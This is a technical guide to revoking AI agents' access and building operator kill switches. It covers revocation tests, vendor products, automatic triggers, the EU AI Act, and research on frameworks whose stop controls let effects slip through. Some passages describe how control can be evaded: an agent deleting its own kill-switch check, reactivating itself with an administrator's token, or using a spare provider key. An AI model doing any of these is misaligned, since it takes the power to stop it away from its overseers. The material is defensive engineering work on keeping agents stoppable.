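### Testing revocation with a test agent

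An operator can apply the same approach on a small scale by revoking a harmless agent and looking for its effects:

1. List every gateway and every tool server that accepts the real agent's tokens.
2. Register a test agent with the same kinds of access, limited to test records. Control it with a simple script instead of a model, because a model may stop trying after a refusal or two.
3. Have the script write numbered records through each gateway in turn, and check that they arrive. Otherwise, a broken script could look like a successful revocation.
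4. Renew the test agent's access token, then revoke the agent with the same controls that staff would use in an emergency. Note the time.
5. Keep the script running until just before the token would expire. Any refusal after that could be due to expiry.
6. Collect a receipt from every gateway, with the time at which it applied the revocation.
7. Search the tools themselves for records that the script sent after the revocation.

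If every gateway has issued a receipt and the tools have no records sent after the last receipt, the revocation took effect. The latest record that a tool accepted gives the residual window. A few records sent before the revocation may appear late because the tools are finishing work they had already accepted, but the record numbers identify them.

A missing receipt means that the revocation is incomplete, even if no later records appear. Liu and colleagues' own monitoring program is stricter and reports a violation if any call succeeds during the observation period, even if a receipt arrives later. This rule suits a test in which the script waits for all the receipts, since no call should succeed once they have all arrived.

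The script has to call often enough to measure each gateway's delay usefully. At two calls a second across eight gateways, it reaches each one every four seconds, so it can only measure the delay to within four seconds. Eight calls a second would reduce this to one second.

If the gateways share an address, the script can't control which one it reaches. Suppose one gateway out of 20 has missed the revocation and calls reach the gateways at random. A single test call has a 95% chance of missing the faulty gateway. The chance that every call misses it is still about 5% with 60 calls, but negligible with 200.

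Many gateways don't issue receipts. The operator may be able to query those gateways for the test agent's current status instead, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't show when the gateway applied the change. Where gateways do issue receipts, collecting them shouldn't take much time or hardware. Liu and colleagues' monitor stored receipts from 1,024 gateways in about four seconds, using a simple database on one machine.

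The operator should also run the test after deliberately blocking one receiver's connection to its gateways. When the agent is revoked, the missing receipts should trigger an alarm within seconds. If the control screen just shows "revoked", staff would miss the same fault in a real emergency. They also need a plan for responding to the alarm, such as blocking the silent gateways from the network or sending their calls through a live lookup until the receipts arrive. Any change to the authorization server, the receivers or the gateways is a good reason to repeat both tests.

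## Operator kill switches

With a kill switch, the operator on duty finds the agent in a console and presses a button, instead of having to work out in an emergency which tokens to revoke and where. The effect depends on which record the button changes and which program reads that record. Vendors use the term "kill switch" for products that cut off quite different things.

### What the button changes

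| What the switch cuts | What it changes | Program that enforces it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | A rule at the gateway between agents and models | That gateway, at each request to a model | Steps the model has already proposed |
| New tokens | The agent's registration | The authorization server, at each renewal | Calls with unexpired access tokens |
| Live tokens | Entries in a revocation registry | Resource servers that look tokens up | Calls to servers that check only signatures |
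| Tool calls | The agent's status | The gateway in front of the tools, at each call | Calls that bypass the gateway |
| The process | No record | The operating system, which ends the program | Other copies, scheduled jobs, anyone with a stolen token |

One button can do several of these things. For the mail agent, the most useful pair is refusing tool calls at the gateway, which stops most calls at once, and refusing new tokens, which ends access within ten minutes at any service the gateway doesn't cover. The console should show the result of each change separately, because a single "stopped" message could hide a failure.

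### A flag read before every action

The simplest kill switch is a value in shared storage that the agent's program reads before it acts:

```
repeat until the task is done:
    action = next step from the model
    status = read "mail-agent" from the flag store
    if the read fails, or status is not "run":
        stop
    carry out the action
```

The mail agent reads the flag before every call, so at most one more call should start after an operator changes it. If the agent instead reads the flag once per model reply, it may carry out every step in that reply before it stops.

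Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, publishes a working kill switch and tests it on a deliberately bad agent that calls a pretend paid tool five times a second and never finishes. Hemingway's main rule is that the kill-switch flag must be somewhere the agent can't write to. The demonstration code breaks this rule by keeping the flag in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. A running Python program can change its own copy of the variable, and an operator normally can't change that copy from outside. Anyone who copies the code needs to move the flag to a shared data store or a feature-flag service, as Hemingway recommends for real use.

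The code also lets the agent continue if the flag is missing, although Hemingway recommends failing closed. The pseudocode above stops the agent in that case.

Even with both repairs, the agent's own program still does the reading. An old copy of the program may lack the check, and a thief with a stolen token won't run it. A coding agent that can edit its own files could delete it. Moving the check to the gateway removes these weaknesses for every call that passes through it:

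```
for each call that arrives:
    stops = read the list of stops
    if the list can't be read:
        refuse
    if stops contains "all agents", this agent, this session,
       or this agent's use of this tool:
        refuse the call and log it
    otherwise forward the call
```

The flag in the agent's program is still worth keeping. A gateway can only refuse calls, but the program can respond to the flag by finishing the current record, saving its progress and shutting down cleanly, as the stop controls in some agent frameworks do.

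*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) uses the term "external kill switch" differently, for text on a web page or in a tool's output that makes an agent stop when the agent reads it. This could help a website's owner, who has no control over a visiting agent's credentials. But it works only if the model accepts the correction, a disposition that safety researchers call corrigibility. An operator who controls the agent's access doesn't need to rely on the model's corrigibility.

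### Okta: three records, then a gateway

Okta sells identity services, including authorization servers. In June 2026 Okta documented its kill switch for AI agents as a manual procedure:

1. Deactivate the AI agent's record.
2. Deactivate the application linked to the agent.
3. Deactivate the associated authorization server.

After all three steps, the agent can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire unless an administrator also revokes them. The mail agent could therefore make up to 1,200 more calls after the third step. If each step takes 20 seconds, the agent also makes 120 calls during the procedure. The third step also prevents any other agents that get their tokens from the same authorization server from renewing them.

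Okta's support documentation is a better guide for operators than its marketing, because it lists the steps that staff have to take and what still works afterwards. The marketing gives a different impression, with a blueprint for companies that use agents stating that Okta can "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent departs from its task.

In July 2026 Okta announced that an operator could now block an agent's new connections at Okta's gateway without replacing credentials or interrupting other agents. According to Okta's documentation of status types, deactivating an agent also blocks requests with unexpired tokens if the agent's calls pass through the gateway. In the release notes for 1 December 2026, Okta (2026) lists a new log event for requests that the gateway refuses because the agent is deactivated.

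If all the mail agent's calls pass through this gateway, deactivating the agent should stop them without waiting for its tokens to expire. Calls the agent made directly to the customer database would still get through until its tokens expired.

### CrowdStrike: the route to the model

The security company CrowdStrike released its kill switch on 3 November 2026. Shipley, a CrowdStrike executive, had earlier told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch in the form customers might expect. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the new control blocks an agent's access to AI models through CrowdStrike's gateway or a connected gateway from another company. CrowdStrike was still developing controls for computers, cloud services, identities, applications and browsers. It also planned to add a way to end an agent's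 process but gave no date.

Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, reports for CNBC that the tool can stop agents, keep them from relaunching and cut off their access to the company's network. CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, also spoke to CNBC about killing a process "at the root". CrowdStrike (2026) makes a narrower claim in its own announcement, promising quick control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment later. Until the company documents more, operators should plan only on control over model access.

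Even after losing access to its model, the mail agent could still carry out the steps it had already received. If its program had a spare key for another model provider, it could get new steps from there, so the company's network also has to block direct connections to providers.

The block may also be too broad. On its product page, CrowdStrike describes cutting off designated models and providers, and lists enforcement by type of agent as "coming soon". If the operator blocks the mail agent's model, other agents that reach it through that gateway may stop too.

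| What stops | Okta's June 2026 procedure | Okta, for an agent behind its gateway | CrowdStrike, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | No | No | Yes, through a connected gateway |
| New tokens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calls with live tokens | Only after a separate revocation | Yes, at the gateway | No |
| The process | No | No | Planned |

Cutting off access to the model is the better response when the harm is the cost of running it. Hemingway describes a four-agent system in which two agents messaged each other in a loop, thousands of times a day, for eleven days. Every health check was normal, and the company found out from a $47,000 invoice. Revoking the agents' access to outside tools might not have stopped the loop, but cutting off the model would have.

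### Choosing how much to stop

If the mail agent reads mail correctly but writes wrong addresses to the database, the operator may only need to cut off its database access. Okta keeps a separate status for each agent, key, connection, tool server, resource server and gateway. Deactivating the mail agent's connection to the database would leave its mailbox access in place. Deactivating the database's tool server would cut off every agent that uses it, which is the right choice if the tool itself is compromised.

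Descope, another identity company, lets an operator choose the scope with filters in a revocation request:

| Filters | What the request revokes |
|---|---|
| Agent and user | One user's grant to one agent |
| Tool server and user | All of that user's grants on one server |
| User alone | Every agent acting for that user, on every server |

A request meant to stop one agent can stop all of a worker's agents if the operator leaves out a filter. Descope's reply includes the number of grants revoked, which the operator can compare with the number expected. The operator should check a count of zero immediately, because a mistyped identifier may have matched nothing and left the agent running.

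Operators are better off knowing what a revocation covers before they confirm it. The confirmation screen in Descope's *Revoke access*, a product demonstration, names the agent and the user and warns that every token under that user's grant, three in the example, will stop working. It also shows that no data will be lost and that the agent's record will stay in the directory. The revocation covers only that user, so an operator with a faulty agent would have to repeat it for every other user who had approved the agent.

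Besides the token count, a useful preview for the mail agent would list its three services, its sub-agents, any scheduled file exports and the address changes in progress, so the operator can see which work will stop. The agent would keep making 120 calls a minute while the operator read this, so the console could pause it as soon as the operator selects it and show the preview before any permanent step.

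Operators need a way to stop a large group of agents at once. Shipley put the number of agents involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, at between 1,000 and 1,400. If an operator needed 20 seconds to deactivate each agent, deactivating 1,200 would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. One entry for "all agents", or for all agents of one owner, would stop them together, including any that the operator hadn't yet found. It would also stop agents that are working properly, so it should start as a pause.

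### Pausing, revoking and restoring

*Agent Lifecycle*, documentation for agent tools from the software company GDP Labs, recommends suspending a suspect agent immediately, investigating its logs and its delegations to other agents, and revoking it only after confirming the problem. Revocation is permanent and affects every chain of delegation that includes the agent. Suspension blocks new delegations but is reversible, so an operator who isn't sure can suspend an agent within seconds and do little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

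In GDP Labs' system, a suspended agent's existing tokens still work because they are self-contained, so the company recommends short token lifetimes. Operators should check whether pausing an agent in their own product stops its existing tokens from working. A pause should cut access as completely as a revocation and differ only in being easy to undo.

Deactivating an agent in Okta leaves its credentials unchanged. If the operator stopped the mail agent because someone had copied its private key, reactivating the agent could let the thief sign in again, so the operator has to replace the key first. Okta allows staff to deactivate a key only if the agent has at least two, so they need to add the new key before deactivating the old one.

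A careful restoration of the mail agent might go like this:

1. Find the cause and fix it.
2. Replace every credential that someone might have copied.
3. Check for address changes that the agent left half done.
4. Restore read access and compare the agent's proposed changes with the emails.
5. Restore write access at a reduced rate.

An agent restarts at a reduced rate because work builds up during a pause. After two hours, a busy mail agent could have 14,400 calls waiting. A slow restart gives staff time to notice if the agent's first repairs are wrong.

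### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Okta's June documentation states that policy violations and strange behaviour do not trigger its kill switch. The company had automatic triggers on its roadmap but had not released any. In the meantime, it advised customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for staff. CrowdStrike's product can detect an agent's activity, but according to Subin, a person has to decide to cut the agent off or reinstate it.

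Waiting for a person to use the kill switch adds delay. In the running example, the alarm goes off at 10:04 and the operator decides at 10:06. In those two minutes, the agent makes 240 calls that an automatic trigger could have stopped. At three in the morning, if someone takes 20 minutes to wake up, sign in and read the alert, the agent can make 2,400 calls. In the $47,000 loop, there was no alarm to answer. If the agents spent at a steady rate, a $500 spending limit would have stopped them in less than three hours.

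False alarms are the main argument against automatic triggers. Suppose a company has 200 agents and a detector checks each one every hour, raising a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. The trigger will stop about five healthy agents a day, or 144 a month. If there is also one real incident a month and the detector catches it, only one stop in 145 will be justified.

Whether this is tolerable depends on how long each stop lasts and what it interrupts. If staff clear each false alarm in 15 minutes, the company loses about 72 minutes of agent work a day across all 200 agents. That loss is minor if the agents sort mail. But a stop at midnight may last until morning, and one in the middle of a payroll run could leave some employees unpaid.

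Bhakti Pitre, who is in charge of the AI security product at the software company ServiceNow, argues that the response to a problem with an agent should match the risk (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*). Pitre accepts the term "kill switch" but says it is "not just a button". An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. An agent that is allowed to offer discounts of up to 10%, and starts offering 100% after a hostile instruction, needs to be cut off immediately. To tell the cases apart, staff have to know which business processes depend on the agent. ServiceNow sells software that maps those dependencies, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

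Bernard takes nearly the opposite view of ending a process: "You either kill the AI and the agent, or you don't." That is true of a process, but a graduated response uses the many settings between full access and none. Pitre's discount example also shows that a kill switch shouldn't be the only protection. If the pricing system refused any discount above 10%, the agent couldn't give away the goods, and several refused attempts in a row would be a good reason to pause it automatically.

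For the mail agent, a graduated scheme could look like this:

| Sign of trouble | Automatic response | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| No results for an hour | None | Whether to pause and investigate |
| Spending above the daily limit | Block model access | Whether to raise the limit |
| Unusually many address changes | Block database writes | Whether the changes are correct |
| Attempts to use a forbidden tool | Pause all tool access | Whether to revoke the agent |
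| Known theft of its key | Pause all access and renewals | When to issue a new key and restore access |

Every automatic response in the table is reversible, which limits the harm from a false alarm without delaying the response to a real emergency until a person can act. The scheme can still fail if the detector misclassifies a serious attack as a minor fault, so an operator should always be able to go straight to a complete stop.

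### Who may press it

SC Media reports that Okta assigns each agent a human owner who supervises it and is responsible for what it does. The owner of the mail agent probably knows best what will happen if it stops. But the agent may be running when its owner is asleep or on holiday, so on-call staff also need the right to pause it without asking the owner first.

Like a registry, a kill switch is open to sabotage. Detection.FYI's *Attempt to Revoke Okta API Token* reproduces a rule that the software company Elastic wrote for a related danger. The rule raises an alert whenever someone tries to revoke a token that programs use to manage Okta, because losing one may disrupt services. It includes instructions for identifying the person, device and location behind the attempt. A company could monitor its agent kill switch in the same way, as long as the alert doesn't delay stopping the agent.

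An agent must not be able to restore its own access. *AI agents*, in Okta's developer documentation, describes one request that deactivates an agent and another that reactivates it. An inactive agent can't sign in as itself to send the second request. But its program can send the request as an administrator if it also holds an administrator's token or uses a browser in which an administrator has signed in.

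An agent could reactivate a disabled agent without any hostile intent. For example, an agent that helps the IT department might be told to find out why the address updates have stopped, discover that the mail agent is inactive, and reactivate it as a repair. Agents should therefore never run under an administrator's account, and the gateway should block them from the interface that changes agents' statuses. GDP Labs deliberately keeps its reactivation function off the gateway.

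A company could also require a person to sign in again before reactivating an agent, ideally with something a program can't supply, such as a fingerprint or a physical key. In May 2025, Okta introduced a similar optional setting that makes administrators authenticate again before they create a management token (Okta, 2025).

### Records and drills

After each use of the switch, staff should be able to find out who pressed it, when and why, what it covered, when the first refusal occurred, and which call was the last to succeed. Okta's new log event records refusals at its gateway. If the log shows none, the agent has either stopped making calls or is sending them by another route, and staff can tell which only from the tools' own records. Descope's demonstration adds the revocation to an audit log and keeps the agent's record, so investigators can still find the agent's history after revocation.

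A drill measures how long people take to respond, as well as the technical delay measured by revoking a test agent in the previous section. The security team could trigger an alert about the test agent at an unannounced time and record how long the person on duty takes to answer it, find the agent in the console and stop it. If those steps took four minutes, three minutes and one minute, the real mail agent would have made 960 calls before any technical delay began. In that case, a direct link from the alert to the agent's page in the console would prevent more calls than a faster gateway.

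The person who uses the kill switch in a drill shouldn't be the one who wrote the instructions. Some drills should take place at night, and at least one should assume that the company's usual sign-in service is down, since staff may need it to open the console. A drill should also include restoring the agent, because staff who have never restored one may hesitate to use the kill switch.

### What the law requires

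Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. An automatic trigger alone can't satisfy this duty, because the Act gives the power to a person. Abruptly cutting off an agent's access may not satisfy it either, if that leaves a payment or a medical record half finished.

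The duty depends on what a system is for. The Act's high-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so an agent that ranks applicants would normally need a stop control. The mail agent probably would not, because updating addresses isn't a listed high-risk use.

The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Companies can confirm the date for their own system in the current consolidated text of the Act.

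Subin reports that members of the US Congress from both parties introduced a bill in the summer of 2026 that would require AI companies to build shutdown capabilities into their models. Critics object that an emergency stop is too complicated to implement across many systems and data centres. The bill is aimed at companies that make models, so even if it passed, a business running a mail agent would probably still need its own way to revoke the agent's access.

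## Actions already under way when access is revoked

Revocation and kill switches stop an agent from making new calls, but they may not stop work it has already started. A server usually checks an agent's permission when it accepts a request. The requested action can take effect minutes or hours later, and the program carrying it out may not need the agent's token.

The mail agent could leave several kinds of unfinished work behind:

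| Unfinished work | Example | Why it continues after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted call | The database server is partway through an address change | The server checked the token at the start |
| Queued job | Confirmation letters are waiting for a printing service | The printing service uses its own credentials |
| Scheduled task | A file export is due tonight | The scheduler starts it without the agent |
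| Retry | A server repeats a change that failed earlier | The server kept the original request |
| Reservation | The agent has booked a place in tonight's print run | Another program can confirm the booking |

A service may still be processing an agent's queued requests after the agent's tokens stop working. Suppose the mail agent has ordered one letter a second for an hour, and the printing service handles one every two seconds. When the operator revokes the agent's access, 1,800 letters are still waiting, and the service needs another hour to print them. Customers would still receive these letters even if the residual window were zero, with no server accepting another call from the agent.

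### Cancellation is a request

When access is revoked, a client can try to cancel unfinished work. In the Model Context Protocol, it cancels an ordinary request by sending a notification or, over HTTP, by closing the connection that would carry the reply. The protocol recommends that servers then stop processing the request, but they may ignore a notification if it arrives after the work is finished or if the work can't be cancelled. Clients should ignore any reply that arrives after they cancel, but they should still log it because it may be the only evidence that an action, such as changing an address, was completed.

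For long jobs, a server can return a task identifier instead of a result, and the client checks on the task later. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines a separate request for cancelling a task. The server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, so the task's status may stay at "working" after the acknowledgement and eventually change to "completed".

An operator needs a task's identifier to cancel it or check its status, and the agent's program may delete its copy of the identifier as soon as it requests cancellation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of the protocol removed the request for listing tasks. A gateway should therefore record the identifier of every task an agent starts, so that the operator can find the tasks after the agent has gone.

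The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for agents to give each other tasks, offers no stronger guarantee. *Cancel Agent Task*, a documentation page for the Agno agent framework, which supports the protocol, warns that a "canceled" status acknowledges the request but doesn't prove that the worker has stopped. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* describes cancellation as cooperative and notes that the agent may already have finished. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its cancellation request, says only that the caller should expect no more updates on the task if the agent supports cancellation. An operator could easily mistake the lack of updates for proof that the work has stopped.

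### What six agent frameworks did when told to stop

Many agents run on a framework, a software library that passes the model's proposed actions to tools. Frameworks usually let developers pause an agent for a person's approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls keep actions from taking effect in six open-source frameworks. The tests used ordinary functions instead of a model, so only the framework's behaviour could affect the result. Each function logged when its effect happened.

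The approval test combined a request for a person's approval with a separate action in the same step. The control failed if that action took effect while the run was waiting for the person. For example, the mail agent might ask for permission to delete a customer's record and, in the same step, email the customer to confirm the deletion. If the email goes out during the pause and the person then rejects the deletion, the customer is left with a false message.

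The resume test checked whether the framework would repeat a change if a run made it, paused for approval and then continued. In the cancellation test, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was working and checked whether the tool's effect came after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The timeout test did the same with a deadline instead of a cancellation.

| Framework | Effect during approval pause | Effect repeated on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after reported timeout |
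|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CrewAI | No approval gate | Not tested | Yes | No, but the effect still happened |

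All five frameworks with an approval gate failed the approval test. They represent four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph. CrewAI has no gate to test because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

The approval gate fails because it pauses only its own branch of the work. The framework runs the other branch in the same step, so that branch's effect is complete before anyone can respond. Khan confirmed this with 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 effects that shared a step with the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. Developers who use LangGraph can therefore protect an action by placing it after the approval request instead of alongside it.

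LangGraph repeats actions on resume for a different reason. Both versions restart the interrupted step from the beginning, including any change the step made before it paused. This is harmless if the step sets a customer's address, but it can send a payment twice. The three frameworks that passed this test record completed work.

Whether cancellation stops a Python tool can depend on how the tool runs, which the operator never sees. A framework can interrupt an asynchronous tool, which pauses at intervals to let other work proceed, but it can't interrupt a tool running on a separate worker thread. Khan tested both kinds in three of the frameworks, and only the tools on worker threads had effects after cancellation. A developer could therefore weaken an agent's stop button just by moving a slow database call to a worker thread.

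The timeout results show that better designs are possible. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer finds out about the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI avoids reporting a timeout too early, but only by waiting for the late work to finish.

Khan doesn't call these results bugs, since none of the frameworks formally guarantees that every effect will stop. Khan's complaint is that the names of the controls and the documentation lead operators to expect this. Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, makes no such guarantee about approvals and behaved similarly in Khan's tests. It avoided repeating completed work, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval. Work also continued after cancellation unless the tool regularly checked in with Temporal.

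### How often models trigger the approval failure

The approval failure can happen only when a model proposes an important action and another call in the same turn. To measure how often this leads to a real failure, Khan ran four models on three tasks that earlier tests had shown were likely to trigger it. LangGraph carried out the models' proposals, with the approval request on one branch and the important action on the other.

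| Model | Runs | Effect during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 215 |

The failure occurred in 18% of runs, including every run where the model proposed the calls together. It always occurs in those runs because of how LangGraph schedules a step, so the 18% measures how often these models combined the calls on tasks chosen to encourage it. With GPT-4o, the failure also occurred in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

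GPT-4o and Claude usually proposed one change at a time on ordinary benchmark tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which the models used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. They proposed changes in 71 of these turns and never combined a change with a lookup. GPT-4o proposed two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns that included a change, while Claude never did.

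This habit depends partly on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that called for two separate actions, such as deploying a program and notifying a team, it proposed both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks aren't rare in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks contain at least two changes. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its behavior is a poor guide to that of newer ones. An operator shouldn't rely on any model's habits for a control that is supposed to work every time.

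Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures from users of three of the frameworks. Six described work that was repeated after a resume, two described work that continued after cancellation, and five described problems handling several approvals at once. None described an action that took effect during an approval pause. This failure may be rare in practice, or users may not have noticed it.

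### A gate that must admit every effect

Khan's repair, called SoundGate, is a separate program outside the agent's framework. Before a tool changes anything, it submits the proposed effect to the gate and waits for permission. The submission identifies the run and the effect, and specifies whether a person has to approve it. The gate then applies four rules in this order:

1. If an operator has cancelled the run, refuse the effect.
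2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, keep refusing it.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.

If none of the rules applies, the gate releases the effect and the tool carries it out. The framework may still run both branches during an approval pause, resume a step from the beginning or leave a cancelled tool running, but the tool can't carry out an effect until the gate releases it. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no effect got through during a pause.

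The fourth rule applies to each effect separately, not to the whole run. If the mail agent's confirmation email isn't marked as needing approval, the gate releases it while the deletion is still on hold. Developers therefore have to mark every action that depends on a person's decision, including messages that announce the result.

Each effect also needs a stable name so the gate can detect duplicates. "Confirm address change from email 88" works because a repeated attempt gets the same name. If the program generates a new name for each attempt, the gate treats a retry as a new effect and lets it through. If two different letters share a name, the gate blocks the second one, which is inconvenient but easy to notice.

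The rule about cancelled runs matters most for revocation. A kill switch should cancel the agent's run at the gate as well as revoke its tokens, so that a late worker can't make another change. It must also stop the agent from starting a new run, because the gate keeps a separate record for each run.

### The conditions and cost of the gate

The gate works only if no effect can bypass it. The code that connects a Python tool to the gate is 22 lines long, but developers have to find every tool that can change something. Any tool they miss would bypass the gate, possibly without anyone noticing.

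To close this gap, Khan used Linux network rules that allow a tool's process to reach only the gate. A tool that someone forgot to route through the gate then fails with an error the first time it tries to contact another service. These rules don't cover effects that travel through shared files or between programs on the same computer, so those need further restrictions.

In 20 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the gate delayed writes by a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3. Approval was automatic, and the gate released all 20 writes the agent submitted.

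The delay is that low when the gate keeps its records in memory, where a restart would erase the list of cancelled runs. In Khan's tests, saving each decision to disk before acting on it raised the median delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. The extra few milliseconds are worthwhile for an agent that an operator may need to stop. If the gate is unavailable, tools must not act, so an outage stops the agent from making any changes.

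Khan used computer-checked proofs to verify a model of the gate's rules, then compared the real program with the model over 12 million operations and found no differences. An earlier version of the gate had a serious fault. If a tool resubmitted an effect on hold without marking it as needing approval, the gate released it, and a later approval could release it again.

### Checking permission at the moment of the write

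A short gap remains between the gate's decision and the tool's action. If the gate releases an address change just before 10:06 and the operator revokes the agent's access at 10:06, the database might still store the new address a moment later, because Khan's gate can't recall an effect it has already released.

As a remedy, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that a service check the current permission in the same indivisible operation that makes a change permanent. The operation fails if access has already been revoked, but a later revocation can't prevent the change.

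The permission must also match the exact change. An approval to update ticket 42 doesn't cover ticket 99, and an approval to run a script should no longer apply once the script changes. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories of this kind for three agent products. In 12, an approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, it remained valid after the facts behind it had changed.

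If the database does not hold the approval records itself, the approval service can issue a single-use reservation for one exact change, which the database uses up as it writes that change. The reservation should expire within a few seconds, because the database might still accept it after someone has withdrawn the approval.

To test the idea, Santos-Grueiro asked coding agents to fix bugs and publish the results, then withdrew their permission to publish to the live system before they did so. The publishing service accepted all 12 unauthorised writes when it checked only that its files hadn't changed, and none when it also checked the current permission. In 11 of 12 cases where the agents had no warning of the withdrawal, they then published to a test system instead, which their instructions allowed.

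Telling the agent that its access has been revoked helps, but is less reliable than checking access at the time of the write. In a separate test with five models, a timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised effects by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they had a tool that could have revealed the revocation. Checking at the write doesn't depend on the model, and added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. It requires control over the service that performs the write, or its owner's cooperation.

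### Ending one agent's work across several services

Checking one database can't show what is still in another company's queue. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for determining whether a revoked permission can still have effects anywhere in a known set of services. Their example is a worker that has two separate permissions to act.

In the running example, the worker could be a program that orders letters for both the mail agent and a billing agent. The mail agent has put a letter in the worker's queue and reserved a place in tonight's print run. Even after the operator cancels the mail agent's task, revokes its token and sees its process end, the worker can still take the letter from the queue and confirm the reservation.

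The protocol is designed to stop everything that depends on the mail agent's permission, including the letter, while the worker continues under the billing agent's separate permission. Deleting the worker would also stop the billing agent's legitimate work.

At 10:06:00 a central ledger retires the mail agent's permission. This cut-off stops anyone from issuing new permissions based on it, but doesn't by itself block any tool. The ledger also saves a fixed list of the services to check and the messages already in transit between them.

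**Each tool installs a barrier.** When the printing service is notified of the cut-off, it adds a barrier to its own record of events, say, at 10:06:04, and then rejects any request that depends on the retired permission. If the worker confirmed the reservation at 10:06:02, the printing service had already accepted it and must issue a receipt. Each service orders events by its own record, so the services' clocks don't have to agree.

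Every message that depended on the revoked permission needs a known outcome: a listed service accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired. Otherwise, a message in transit can be missed even when the sender and receiver both report accurately. For example, a worker could report that it has nothing to send and then send a letter to the printing service, which reports an empty queue just before the letter arrives. Each message needs its own identifier, because matching totals could hide one lost message and one duplicate.

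**Return a verdict.** There are three possible results:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every barrier is in place, every message has a known outcome, and the retired permission can't lead to another accepted request |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows that some work could still take effect, or that a service accepted work after its barrier |
| Indeterminate | Some evidence is missing or contradictory |

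The verdict never changes from "indeterminate" to "quiescent" just because a service hasn't replied for a long time. If the evidence shows unfinished work at one service, the verdict is "not quiescent" even if another service hasn't replied. A verdict of "quiescent" requires evidence from the tools themselves, as does the last of the six stages in Liu and colleagues' scheme.

More can still happen after a quiescent verdict. The printing service accepted the letter at 10:06:02, before its barrier, so it may still print the letter that night. The operator can see the letter in the receipt and contact the printing service or warn the customer.

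### What seventeen test cases can show

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, using a local ledger, a real worker process and simulated effects. In the most useful cases, the worker had already scheduled an effect, and the researchers varied only how they tried to stop it.

| Method of stopping the work | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | 2 | Accepted in both |
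| Cut-off without a barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut-off and barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

The barrier still worked in two further cases, one in which the ledger restarted and one in which a program tried to act on an old copy of it. The remaining cases covered problems such as a missing barrier, a message in transit and an attempt to reopen a finished message. All 17 cases produced the expected result. A separate checking program reached the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

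The comparison shows that the barrier, not the cancellation or the cut-off, stops scheduled work. It can't show how often late effects occur, because the researchers chose the cases and fixed the order of events. It also doesn't test whether real services can provide the necessary evidence. The experiment contacted no outside service, even though some case labels referred to familiar protocols.

Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol never returns a false "quiescent" verdict under certain assumptions, including that the list of services is complete and that no request can bypass the barriers. As with the outside gate, the hardest part in practice is probably finding every way an agent can cause an effect.

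### Services that leave the verdict open

Some services offer neither a barrier nor a way to check the status of a job. Suppose the mail agent used an outside email service to schedule a message for midnight. The service acknowledges the operator's cancellation request but provides no further information.

The service may have deleted the message, or it may have ignored the request, in which case it will send the message at midnight. The evidence is the same in both cases, as in Liu and colleagues' proof about receipts, so the only justified verdict is "indeterminate". Asking again or waiting an hour doesn't help if the answers stay the same.

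If the email service reliably guarantees that it discards unsent messages after 24 hours, the operator can close the case the next day. Alternatively, the operator can have the service send all its mail through a server that the operator controls and block the message there.

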